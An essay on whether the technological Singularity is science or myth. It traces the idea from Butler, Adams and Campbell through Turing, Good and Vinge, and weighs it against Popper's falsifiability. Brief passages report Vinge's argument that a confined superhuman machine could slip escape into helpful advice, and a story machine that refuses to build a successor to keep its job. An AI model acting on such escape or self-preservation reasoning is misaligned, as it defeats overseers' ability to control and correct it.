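# Is the Technological Singularity a Scientific Hypothesis or a Science-Fiction Myth?

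## What the Singularity claim says, and what would make it science, fiction or myth

The technological Singularity is the supposed point at which greater-than-human intelligence speeds up progress so much that earlier ways of predicting the future fail. Critics say the idea came from science fiction and its followers treat it as a faith. Defenders answer that the claim must be judged on arguments and evidence, regardless of its origin.

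In 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both announced that the Singularity had arrived, while Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia dismissed the talk as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that none of the executives had defined the word. He tried several definitions and found that the world of July 2026 met none of them. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund that the early stages had begun, in a lecture he published in *Import AI 477* (2026). Anyone who disputes Marcus's verdicts would first need to settle on a definition.

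### Three parts of the claim

In *The Singularity Controversy*, the computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016) tried to draw a single definition from the many in use. He and his colleagues had collected essays from advocates and critics, each followed by a short rebuttal. He concluded that all careful accounts of a Singularity by the middle of this century share three parts: superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity.

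Superintelligence means a mind far better than the best human minds at nearly all intellectual work. Eden explains the gap using IQ scores, which rank people against one another and would lose their meaning for a mind orders of magnitude more able than any of them. Acceleration means that growth in some quantity speeds up. Accounts differ widely on the quantity, which may be intelligence itself, the amount of computation a dollar buys, or economic output.

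Discontinuity means a break in history, after which human affairs cannot go on as before. The metaphor comes from the event horizon of a black hole, a boundary that light from inside cannot cross, so an outside observer cannot see what happens within. Eden allows the break to last anywhere from a few hours to some decades. That range is generous, since a break of several decades is hard to tell from rapid change.

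The word "singularity" misleads readers who know it from mathematics, where it means a point at which a formula stops giving a finite value. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of the term. Only one is progress at an infinite rate, and Sandberg found few people, if any, who think it plausible. The mathematics still matters because it distinguishes two kinds of growth that popular accounts treat as one. Suppose that knowledge X grows according to dX/dt = g·X^φ, where g is a positive constant. If φ is 1, growth is exponential, so X doubles in a fixed time and is finite at every date. If φ is greater than 1, growth is hyperbolic, so each doubling takes less time than the one before and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. For example, if φ is 2 and the first doubling takes eight years, the second takes four and the third takes two,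 and the formula reaches infinity after sixteen years. Sandberg thinks such a formula can fit the facts for a while and then stop applying before that date, because something the model leaves out intervenes.

Eden's three parts need not occur together. The physicist Eric Chaisson, one of the critics in Eden's collection, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity. He argues that, on the scale of cosmic history, the step to superintelligence need be no more important than earlier steps towards complex systems. Sandberg describes a case without acceleration, in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises along a straight line, a + bt, from far below the human level to above it. Because people are bad at telling apart minds much weaker than their own, they see little happening for years and then an apparent leap.

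### Three claims under one name

In a second division that cuts across Eden's, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the advocates into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

The mathematician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965 as a process in which machines that can design machines produce ever better designers in quick succession. Yudkowsky states the strong form by analogy with nuclear fission, in which each improvement in intelligence must set off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement leads to 0.9 others, the process dies out after about ten improvements in total, including the first. If each leads to 1.1 others, the total passes a thousand within fifty rounds and keeps growing until it reaches a physical limit.

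The school of accelerating change holds that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. In its strong form, it holds that the change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, which forecasters can use to predict the date of a future invention. This could be true without an intelligence explosion. Computer chips might keep doubling in speed for another fifty years while human engineers did all the designing. An intelligence explosion could also happen without accelerating change, if a long stretch of flat progress ended with one program that could rewrite itself better than any programmer could.

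Yudkowsky regards the third claim, the event horizon, as the original meaning of "Singularity" and credits it to the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. Its strong form rests on the argument that predicting what a superhuman mind would do requires being at least as intelligent. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion. Anyone who could predict its moves could play as well as it did. But the same example shows how the strong claim might fail even during an intelligence explosion, because a weak player who cannot predict the machine's next move can still say with confidence who will win. The future might also become unpredictable without an explosion, if a single superhuman mind existed and never built a successor.

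According to Yudkowsky, the three core claims support each other, while the strong claims tend to contradict each other. His example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. The forecaster is predicting what lies beyond the horizon and assuming that minds much faster than ours would not change the pace of chip design. A good fit to an exponential curve is therefore evidence for accelerating change but gives little support to the other two claims.

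In Singularity scenarios, the superintelligence is either a machine or people enhanced by drugs, genes or devices that connect brains to computers. Eden reports that writers usually treat the machine route as a danger and the human route as a deliverance from disease and ageing, and he blames much of the confusion in the press on mixing up the two. Either route could lead to an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky points out that people with brain-computer interfaces might use their added intelligence to design better interfaces. But the evidence for the two routes is different. Marcus cites a definition, taken from an interview with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, on which the Singularity is the moment when humans merge with AI through such devices. On that definition, the performance of chatbots and coding systems in 2026 is barely relevant.

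### What a scientific hypothesis needs

A hypothesis must be definite enough for someone to disagree with it. Eden recalls that by 2009 his inquiry had made little progress on the critics' objections, many of them valid, because it was still unclear which arguments they were attacking. Yudkowsky asks for more than a definition, since a thesis also needs premises and a conclusion. He rejects an older account of the Singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it slows, because he thinks nothing follows from it.

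It should also have a mechanism, an account of how each step causes the next. Of the three claims, the intelligence explosion has the most developed one. A recent version, Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion*, divides the mechanism into feedback loops through software, chip technology and chip production. AI systems would probably take over the software loop first, and it has the shortest delays, since each round only requires training a new model. The chip production loop would come last, because each round has to wait for new factories. One part of this account could be wrong while the others hold. For instance, software might improve without speeding up its own improvement, and the two chip loops might still run.

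The best-known demand, made by the philosopher Karl Popper, is that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would count against it. *Falsifiability*, an encyclopedia article on his criterion, explains that if a checkable prediction follows from a hypothesis and turns out false, the hypothesis is also false, since a true statement cannot imply a false one. Popper's model was Einstein's theory of relativity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the theory implied that heavy bodies deflect light, which was highly improbable by the physics of the day, and Arthur Eddington's observations of 1919 could have refuted it. Popper thought psychoanalysis ran no such risk because it could explain any human behaviour. He wanted scientists to agree beforehand on which observations would refute a theory. He thought Marxism had begun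 as a science but stopped being one when its followers met each failed prediction with a new excuse.

Forecasts about the Singularity fit this criterion awkwardly. The claim that "a machine will some day surpass all human minds" may well be true, but no finite wait can refute it. Adding "by 2045" makes it possible to refute. But forecasters who postpone the date protect the claim from refutation, as Popper said Marxists did when they reinterpreted their theory after its predictions failed.

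Many versions say that if AI systems come to design AI systems, and nothing interferes, progress will speed up. Popper had no objection to conditional predictions, and thought "if X takes place, then Y will take place" was the typical form of prediction in natural science. But nobody can test this forecast until the condition holds, and advocates can explain away almost any failure by saying that something interfered. They can make the claim easier to test by listing in advance the kinds of interference that would count, such as a chip shortage or a legal ban, and by naming quantities to measure before the condition is fully met. Yudkowsky's ratio of further improvements to each improvement is one such quantity, at least in principle.

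Popper's objection to long-range prophecy is more serious. He argued that astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, unlike human society. He also warned against mistaking a trend, which may stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change, for a universal law, and gave technical progress as an example. This objection counts heavily against dates extrapolated from a curve, but less against the intelligence explosion, which rests on a mechanism.

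Popper held that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge, and that the course of history depends on such knowledge. If he was right, the future has always been unpredictable in this sense, even without superintelligence. Someone who claims that an event horizon is approaching must therefore mean something stronger, perhaps that the span over which forecasts work is shrinking from decades to months. That could be tested by comparing how accurate five-year forecasts were in different decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's version is harder to test. The Week reports his suggestion that people might cross the horizon without noticing, as a traveller falling into a black hole would. If so, nobody could observe the crossing as it happened.

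Imre Lakatos was among the critics of Popper's criterion. In the nineteenth century two astronomers used Newton's theory to work out where an unseen planet must lie, and an observer in Berlin found Neptune there. Popper took this as a severe test that Newton's theory had passed. Lakatos argued that if the observer had found nothing, physicists would have blamed the atmosphere, or a belt of asteroids hiding the planet, and kept the theory. In his view scientists give up a large theory only when the research programme around it slowly stops producing results. By this standard one missed prediction date does not refute the Singularity claim, but a long run of them would count against it if nothing was gained in between except new dates.

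A Singularity hypothesis could be scientific and still turn out to be false. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum argued, against Popper, that Freud's theories were falsifiable, and then judged them unsuccessful on the evidence.

### Myth, and the origin of an idea

"Myth" has two senses that the debate often mixes up. In everyday speech, a myth is a widely held false belief. In the study of religion and culture, it is a story that gives a community meaning and hope, whether or not its events could happen. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, writes of technology "prophets" who push a narrative in which godlike AI is inevitable and only they can keep humanity safe from it. This charge is about how the story serves the people who tell it, so it could be fair even if someone built such a machine the following year. A critic needs evidence about machines and the growth of technology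 to show that the Singularity is a myth in the everyday sense, but needs evidence about believers to show that it is one in the other sense, such as what they hope for and how they react when a predicted date passes.

Philosophers of science make a similar distinction for ideas in general, between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrived at an idea, and the context of justification, which is how the idea is defended by test and argument. Hans Reichenbach introduced the terms in 1938, though Alan Richardson notes in *Freedom in a scientific society* that the distinction is older. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* traces it to the nineteenth century, when more scientists came to judge a hypothesis by comparing its consequences with observation. An idea's merit then no longer depended on whether it came from patient induction or from what William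 Whewell called a "happy thought". Philosophers still disagree about exactly where to draw the line.

The genetic fallacy is treating a belief's origin as if it settled whether the belief is true. The Blog of the APA's *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021) gives the example of rejecting smoking bans because Nazi Germany had one. The argument fails because overwhelming evidence, independent of the Nazis, shows that smoking does harm. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, adds that learning a belief came from an unreliable source, such as a fortune-telling toy, may remove the reason for holding it but does not give a reason to think it false, since the toy is right about half the time.

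A claim can therefore be both a hypothesis and a science-fiction myth. Suppose a novelist imagined thinking machines, with each generation taking half as long to build as the last, and some readers found in the book a promise of escape from death. An engineer could still check the claim against a record of build times. Successive times of four, two and one years would fit it, while four, four and five years would not.

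## Runaway machines in stories, essays and mathematics, 1863–1965

Critics who trace the Singularity to science fiction are making a claim about dates that can be checked against the texts. The parts of the idea are best traced separately, because accelerating progress, machines superior to people, and machines that design better machines entered print at different times and in different kinds of writing. A likeness between two texts does not prove that the later author knew the earlier one, so a claim of influence needs evidence such as a citation or an acknowledgement.

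### Butler's letter and his novel

On 13 June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". Cellarius was Samuel Butler, a young Cambridge graduate who farmed sheep in the hills. He had read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after it came out and was applying it to technology. He traced all machinery back to the lever, looked at the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, and concluded that machines had advanced enormously while plants and animals had hardly changed. He wrote that people were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and that this power would one day serve machines as intellect serves us. He predicted that "in the course of ages" humans would find themselves the inferior race, and that the machines would keep them as people keep horses and dogs.

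The letter is an essay, and partly a joke. Butler considers the mating of steam engines and ends by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine. He nevertheless makes two parts of the later claim, that superior machines will succeed humans and that people will lose control to them. He also compares the speed of technical change with the speed of evolution, as Singularity authors still do. He does not describe a machine that uses its intellect to make a better machine. He noticed that machinery was already helping to make machinery, but in his account machines improve through the preferences of their human users, as animals evolve through natural selection. Cleverer machines therefore do not hasten the next improvement, and he expects the process to take ages.

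Butler wrote about the idea three times before turning it into fiction. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of ideas about self-reproducing machines, describes his second letter to The Press in 1865, which treated machines as extra limbs of the human body, and an essay in a London journal the same year. His novel *Erewhon* followed in 1872. In three chapters called "The Book of the Machines", he pointed out that a complicated machine resembles a city more than a single creature, so machines might reproduce collectively even if none could copy itself. He also saw no limit to how far machines could improve if each generation passed its improvements on to the next. But people still bred the machines, because they believed it was in their interest.

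Others had similar thoughts in those decades. The narrator of Benjamin Disraeli's novel *Coningsby* (1844) marvels at machines making machines, though he is describing the real factories of Manchester. In 1860 the American botanist Asa Gray, reviewing Darwin, asked his readers to imagine boats that could breed. Alfred Marshall, later a founder of neoclassical economics, gave the most technical version in a paper he read to a Cambridge discussion club around 1867. He described a machine in which a band joined any two wheels that turned together and tightened with each repetition, so that afterwards one wheel would tend to turn the other. In this way the machine could learn to associate one thing with another. It might also make slightly varied copies of itself, and the copies best at finding fuel would last longest. Marshall's paper was not published until 1994, so it can hardly have influenced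 the later debate.

George Eliot's last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), shows how hard it is to infer influence from similarity. In one chapter, the narrator foresees machines that repair and reproduce themselves and make even the most skilled human minds redundant. Butler thought she had taken this idea from *Erewhon*. *Babbage Meets Darwin* points out that she may well have arrived at it alone, since she had read Darwin within days of publication and lived among people who argued about whether animals were machines.

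### A historian's curve

The historian Henry Adams, a great-grandson of the American president John Adams, was the first person in this record to put a date on the break, though he was not thinking about intelligent machines. Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable* that he formulated a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 by generalising the rate at which coal extraction doubled to technology as a whole. He later extended the law to thought itself, which he believed advanced as regularly as bodies obey the laws of motion. In 1909 he predicted that by 2025 at the latest the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity".

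Adams meant this as a law of history, so it belongs with the non-fiction, but its mathematics is weak. If coal output doubles every ten years, it doubles twelve times between 1905 and 2025 and ends about 4,100 times as large, which is still finite. A curve that becomes vertical in 2025 requires hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, and a steady doubling of coal output gives no reason to expect that. The step from coal to thought is weaker still, because thought, unlike coal, has no agreed unit.

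Adams did name a date, which has now passed, so his prediction, taken literally, was falsifiable and turned out false. If he meant only that progress would by now be bewilderingly fast, the prediction is harder to refute but less informative. Fisher and Severini call him a forerunner whom most histories of the Singularity overlook, which suggests that he resembles the later authors but did not influence them.

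### The loop appears in the magazines

Machines that design their own improved successors, the core idea of the intelligence explosion, appear in fiction by 1929. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, another chapter of the same history, covers the stories of the period. Two well-known early works describe machines that maintain or build machines but do not improve them. The machine in E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) looks after humanity and repairs itself until its repair system fails. Forster acknowledged Butler's influence on the story. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), robots do most of the work in the factory that makes robots, but they depend on a secret human formula and do not improve on it.

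"Automata", by the British author S. Fowler Wright, appeared in the American magazine *Weird Tales* in 1929. It extends the accelerating technology of Wright's day into the far future, where machines first reproduce without human help and then design their offspring, and humanity dies out. The story is perhaps the earliest of its kind in the American magazines, and it combines acceleration with self-design, which Butler and Adams had not done.

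John W. Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932) comes closer still to the modern idea, combining superintelligence, repeated redesign and great speed. The philosopher David Chalmers names it as an antecedent of the intelligence explosion. In Campbell's future, people and intelligent machines live together in peace until invaders arrive from another solar system. To beat them, the machines design a far more intelligent machine, which leads to further rounds of design, and the last machine in the series drives the invaders off. By then no humans are left. One of the last two men consoles himself that evolution will continue in a better flesh, one that does not need thousands of years for a single step but "overnight leaps ahead to new heights". Three years later, in "The Machine", Campbell described a thinking machine whose makers had set it the task of producing better versions of itself.

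Wright and Campbell were writing fiction, so they did not have to show that any of this would happen. In "The Last Evolution," an invasion prompts the rounds of design, and Campbell decides how many succeed. The stories are therefore evidence about when people had the idea, but not about machines.

The crystallographer J. D. Bernal speculated as freely as the magazine writers, but unlike them he missed the loop of self-improvement, the idea that matters most for the intelligence explosion. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, published in the same year as "Automata", he tried to discuss the far future in a scientifically defensible way. He imagined hollow globes in space, some ten miles across, that could each build another globe, and people who replaced more and more of their bodies with artificial parts. He also expected scientists to create artificial life, but he thought that it would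 serve human purposes and that nobody would let it evolve freely outside experiments.

### Turing on the radio, von Neumann in conversation

The clearest case of a scientist drawing on fiction is Alan Turing, whose mathematics had helped to found computer science. In 1951 he gave two talks on BBC radio about thinking machines. In the first he said that if machines ever overtook us, it would almost certainly be within the next thousand years, a prospect he called remote but not astronomically remote. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a discussion programme made in Manchester, Turing (1951) asked his listeners to assume that intelligent machines were possible and to consider what would follow. He argued that the machines would soon outstrip our "feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that at some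 stage we should expect them to take control, as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

Turing himself names a novel, so his link to fiction is documented. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023), a study of his public statements, goes further and argues that Turing modelled his satire on Butler and Dickens, and that their influence is visible in his conception of an intelligent machine. On this reading, Turing was mocking intellectuals who feared for their position, but he sincerely believed that such machines were possible.

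Turing's argument does not depend on *Erewhon*, though. He had already given his grounds, that the machines would not die and could converse with each other, before he mentioned Butler, and a listener who did not know the novel could follow the argument and dispute it. Butler contributed a picture of the result and perhaps some of the tone. Turing's grounds also differ from those of the intelligence explosion, because his machines grow cleverer by learning, as a child does, and in this passage none of them designs another.

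The word "singularity" enters this history in 1958, when Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann, a mathematician who had died the year before. They had discussed the "ever-accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live. As Ulam told it, history seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam's account is a one-sentence paraphrase and gives no argument. It describes acceleration and a break in history but does not mention intelligent machines.

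Later accounts often credit von Neumann with founding the idea. Vinge (1993), who quotes the passage in *Technological Singularity*, was more careful. He remarked that von Neumann seems to have had normal progress in mind, not the creation of superhuman intellect, which Vinge considered essential to the idea. Von Neumann and Adams are therefore closer to each other than either is to Campbell. Nothing in Ulam's sentence suggests that the term came from a story, and a mathematician hardly needed fiction to find it, since "essential singularity" already meant a point near which a function behaves wildly.

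### Good's argument

I. J. Good named the intelligence explosion and gave it the form in which philosophers still discuss it. He described the mechanism some years before his famous paper, in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a lecture for the computer company IBM. He said that once people had a good enough machine, they could set it to designing an even better one, and an "explosion" would then clearly occur. He said it might end in a Utopia or in the extermination of the human race.

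Good (1962) filled in the steps in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He argued that anyone who could build it could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby for many times the money, and reach "the baby Newton and better" for a small percentage more. The builders would then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good used "explosive" to mean far faster than any previous development in science, a standard historians could at least try to apply. He guessed that the date would be 1978.

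Good (1965) compressed all this into a few sentences in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. His argument has the following premises, shown with what each requires.

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The definition does not show that such a machine is possible. Good needs there to be no ceiling on machine intelligence near the human level, and he needs somebody to pay for going past it.

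2. The design of machines is one of those intellectual activities. This is true almost by definition, but the argument needs design to consist mostly of thinking. If engineers must also build prototypes and wait for test results, a cleverer designer removes only part of the delay.

3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines. Here "better" has to mean better than itself. A machine might surpass every human engineer and still be unable to design its own superior. The first premise offers some comfort, because people who built an ultraintelligent machine would themselves have outdone their own intelligence, but they might have needed decades and thousands of colleagues to do it once.

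4. The better machines could do the same in their turn, so that an intelligence explosion follows and leaves human intelligence far behind. This needs the gains to hold up from one round to the next, and the rounds to be short. Suppose that the first redesign improves the machine by 10 per cent, the next by 5, the next by 2.5, and so on. Every machine is then better than the last, for ever, and yet none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first.

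5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Nothing in the earlier premises supplies the docility.

Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" occur, but he argued less for this step than for any other. He argued more for the first premise. B. V. Bowden, a computer pioneer, had said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because making human brains in the usual way was easier. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical but thought that for double the cost it could probably be made ultraintelligent. No calculation supports the figure. In 1962 he had been more open about the doubts. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he would have bet against it, and suggested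 in a note that a brain with too many neurons might become unmanageable, as some large businesses do. An editor of the 1962 volume added that some problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time, which counts against assuming that cleverer machines would mean faster science.

Most of the 1965 paper deals with how such a machine might work. Good proposed a very large artificial neural network that would learn from reward and punishment and handle ordinary language well, and he connected this design with theories of the brain at the time. He called the work speculative and its conclusions primarily his own opinions. He concluded that people would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. That prediction failed, as had the earlier date of 1978. Both failures count against Good's judgement of how difficult the task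 was, and therefore against his first premise as he dated it. The rest of his argument remains untested because it describes what happens after such a machine exists.

### What Good made of science fiction

Right after the sentence about the last invention, Good called it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." Readers who know the passage only from Vinge's essay will not have seen either remark, because Vinge put an ellipsis there and resumed with a line from Good's conclusions, about forty-five pages later. The ellipsis spans nearly the whole paper, so there is no reason to suspect Vinge of hiding anything.

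The two sentences give the critics some support. "This point" may refer to the explosion or to the need for a docile machine, but either way Good knew that storytellers had made it, and he thought his colleagues had been slow to do so. He did not say that he had learned it from the storytellers. He cites three works where he first mentions the intelligence explosion, all his own non-fiction: the 1962 essay, the IBM lecture, and a 1951 review of a book by D. R. Hartree, a physicist who worked on early computers. He may have read Campbell or a similar writer before 1951, but his papers do not show whether he did.

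Good does use one story, which he doesn't name, about a machine that refuses to design a better machine because it does not want to lose its job. He treats this as a difficulty for his argument and answers that even an egotistical machine could improve itself bit by bit, by acquiring new equipment. This objection is the genre's only visible contribution to his reasoning, and he had raised it and given much the same answer three years earlier without mentioning a story.

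He also seems to have found the association with fiction a nuisance. After discussing whether the machines would make the human race redundant and whether they could feel pain, he granted that his remarks might strike some readers as fanciful, but he considered them real and urgent, and deserving of emphasis "outside of science fiction". He respected the genre for noticing a problem early, but wanted engineers and scientists to work on it.

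### Who was first with what

Good deserves credit for the name "intelligence explosion" and for an explicit argument, but History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits his 1965 paper with the whole concept. Wright described machines designing their offspring thirty years before Good's IBM lecture, and Campbell described a repeated and rapid version of the process twenty-seven years before it. The critics are right that this mechanism, the part of the Singularity that matters most to its present defenders, appeared first in fiction.

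Most of the other ideas behind the Singularity began outside science fiction. Drawing on Darwin, Butler predicted in a newspaper letter that machines would surpass and rule us, nine years before he put the prediction into a novel. A historian drew the dated curve using coal statistics. The idea that accelerating progress might end human affairs as we know them, and the word "singularity" for it, come from a conversation between two mathematicians. If the Singularity means acceleration towards a break in history, it did not begin in science fiction.

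Fiction also had little documented influence on the scientists. Turing cited Butler, whose novel had grown out of non-fiction, as an illustration, and Good praised science fiction and took an objection from it. Good may owe more to the magazines than he recorded, and a letter or diary could still show it. But neither man's argument relies on anything that happens in a story. Removing every reference to fiction would still leave open the question of whether a machine can design one better than itself.

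## Vernor Vinge names the idea, 1983–1998

The charge that the Singularity is science fiction rests mostly on Vernor Vinge, who named the idea and wrote novels around it. He also taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, he published his first story in 1965 and stayed at the university until 2000, when he left to write full time. The dates matter because the idea could have started in either career and passed to the other.

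### The order of the stories and the essays

In March 1966 the magazine *Analog* published Vinge's "Bookworm, Run!". According to Wikipedia's *Bookworm, Run!*, the story's hero is a chimpanzee whom surgeons have made as intelligent as a person and whose brain has a wireless link to a computer. Vinge never wrote the obvious sequel, about the first human to get the same treatment, but he once tried something similar and sent it to John W. Campbell, who edited *Analog* and had written "The Last Evolution" more than thirty years earlier. Campbell rejected it, writing that Vinge couldn't write this story and neither could anyone else. *Vinge law*, a page on the discussion site GreaterWrong, reproduces Vinge's account. He recalled that he had extended technology in a straightforward way and found himself "precipitated over an abyss".

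His novella "True Names" (1981) returned to people who enlarge their minds through computers. Vinge told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that he first used the term "singularity" at a scientific conference, the 1982 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI-82). He argued there that if anyone built an intelligence equal to a human's, things would very soon be different, and in some sense unknowable, because people would no longer supply the creative impetus. In January 1983 he published a short column on the subject in the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls the column his first attempt at the Singularity in print, and it is the earliest example of the word in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*. His novel about the event, *Marooned in Realtime*, followed in 1986.

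Vinge wrote about amplified minds in fiction some seventeen years before he did so in essays. But he introduced the name "singularity", and the claim that history would pass beyond human understanding, in a talk and a column before he used them in a novel. Critics who trace the idea to fiction have a stronger case with Vinge than with Good, because Vinge himself said that "Bookworm, Run!" and its lesson were important to him. However, the lesson was about the difficulty of writing a story, and he then had to argue that this difficulty was evidence about the real world.

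### The opaque wall

The difficulty affects writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out what technology could really do. If such a writer expects machines to surpass people within decades, any story set later should have characters far cleverer than the author, who cannot invent their plans or conversation. Vinge wrote in *Omni* that the Singularity already troubled several of his colleagues. To set a story more than a century ahead, an author needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back far enough for the world to remain intelligible. Ten years later Vinge described the same obstacle as "an opaque wall across the future". Writers had once placed godlike beings millions of years away, but now even an interplanetary empire seemed to lie beyond what they could foresee.

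Vinge concluded from Campbell's letter that a writer should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them only as children or in disguise. His novels handle the problem in other ways. The characters of *Marooned in Realtime*, according to SF Encyclopedia, pass the critical years in suspended time and come out afterwards. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), he divided the galaxy into zones that differ in how much intelligence they permit. The philosopher Max More calls this device clever in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. In the Slow Zone, technical progress levels off after a few hundred years, and people look back on our time as the "era of failed dreams".

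The wall is weak evidence for the Singularity. Writers met it because they already expected superhuman machines, and a novelist who expects none can fill the year 2200 with ordinary people. Because the difficulty follows from the forecast, it cannot support it. A novelist also has to write a superhuman character's actual words, whereas a forecaster may need to predict only the outcome, as with Deep Blue. Damien Broderick, an Australian novelist and critic who wrote an early book on the Singularity, later placed the wall in a literary tradition, observing that writers traditionally represent the sublime through a complete breakdown of knowledge and feeling (Broderick, 2012).

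### The argument of 1993

Vinge gave the full argument in March 1993, at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. The abstract of his *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) opens with the forecast that within thirty years humans would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single entity. People might become so closely connected to computers that they count as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence, but it is a weaker reason than it seems, because the first three all depend on better computer hardware and a stall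 in hardware would block them all.

Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than building an artificial one, since the hardest problems of development have already been solved in people. He remarked that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. This makes his forecast harder to check. If a person with a computer can count as superhumanly intelligent, someone might argue that the predicted event had already happened by 1993. A machine that outthinks everyone unaided would be much harder to dispute.

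Vinge said that he based his thirty-year forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware over several decades, which the roboticist Hans Moravec had charted. He thought that developing the software would probably be a tricky process with many false starts, so he expected self-aware machines only once hardware had gone substantially beyond the power of the brain. But he did not estimate how long the software would take, and the trend in processor speeds provides no information about that.

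Vinge's case for runaway progress rests on an argument about simulation. Natural selection tests a design by letting animals live or die with it. People can imagine the outcome instead, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than evolution could. Machines that ran such simulations faster still would speed up progress again, and Vinge saw no reason why that progress should not include the creation of more intelligent entities, "on a still-shorter time scale". This adds a mechanism to Good's claim that better machines would design better machines. The argument is strongest where a simulation can replace the experiment, as in chess. Elsewhere, researchers would still have to wait for prototypes and test results.

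In a series of posts, the economist Robin Hanson raised two facts against the idea that faster thinking means faster progress (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while the human brain ran at the same speed, and over the last century computers had become far faster without much increase in the rate of progress. The programmer Hal Finney answered that machines might still supply too small a share of the world's thinking to make a difference, and that once they supplied most of it, problem-solving could grow with their numbers. Hanson replied that even then progress might double only every two years, which he was not sure was fast enough for what Vinge described. Finney's answer explains how runaway progress could be consistent with the historical record, but it also means that the record does not support the prediction.

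Vinge then argued that if the Singularity can happen, nobody can prevent it. Every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage, he wrote, that a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He also doubted that people could keep a superhuman machine locked up, as the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed. He compared the machine to a person confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. One hour of the masters' time would give the prisoner about 114 years to devise helpful advice that would incidentally lead to escape. Vinge thought that building rules into the machine's mind would fail too, because any rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than an unrestricted rival.

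Competition gives people a motive to build whatever they can, but it does not show that they can build a superhuman machine. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Vinge's view that such a machine would not be anyone's tool. Governments that believed him would expect to gain nothing by winning the race, which might give them a reason to agree to stop. Vinge could answer that every step before the last still brings an advantage, and that nobody knows beforehand which step is the last. This plausibly explains how a race might continue, but it does not establish that if the Singularity can happen, "it will".

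Vinge also gave dates for the event. The science-fiction writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising such machines within the next thirty. Vinge responded that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The abstract sets an earlier deadline, thirty years from the symposium, which passed in March 2023. But that deadline covers only the "technological means", which would be hard to identify without seeing the result. The 2005–2030 prediction is therefore the better test, and that period has not yet ended.

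### Signs that it was not coming

Vinge described what the world would look like if he was wrong. He started from a workshop that Thinking Machines Corporation, a computer maker, held in August 1992. A minority there believed that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, in which case the machines might be ten billion times less powerful than the brain.

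These estimates lead to very different dates. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a factor of a thousand takes about ten doublings, or fifteen years, and hardware reaches the level of the brain around 2007. A factor of ten billion takes about 33 doublings, or fifty years, so hardware reaches that level around 2042, well outside the window.

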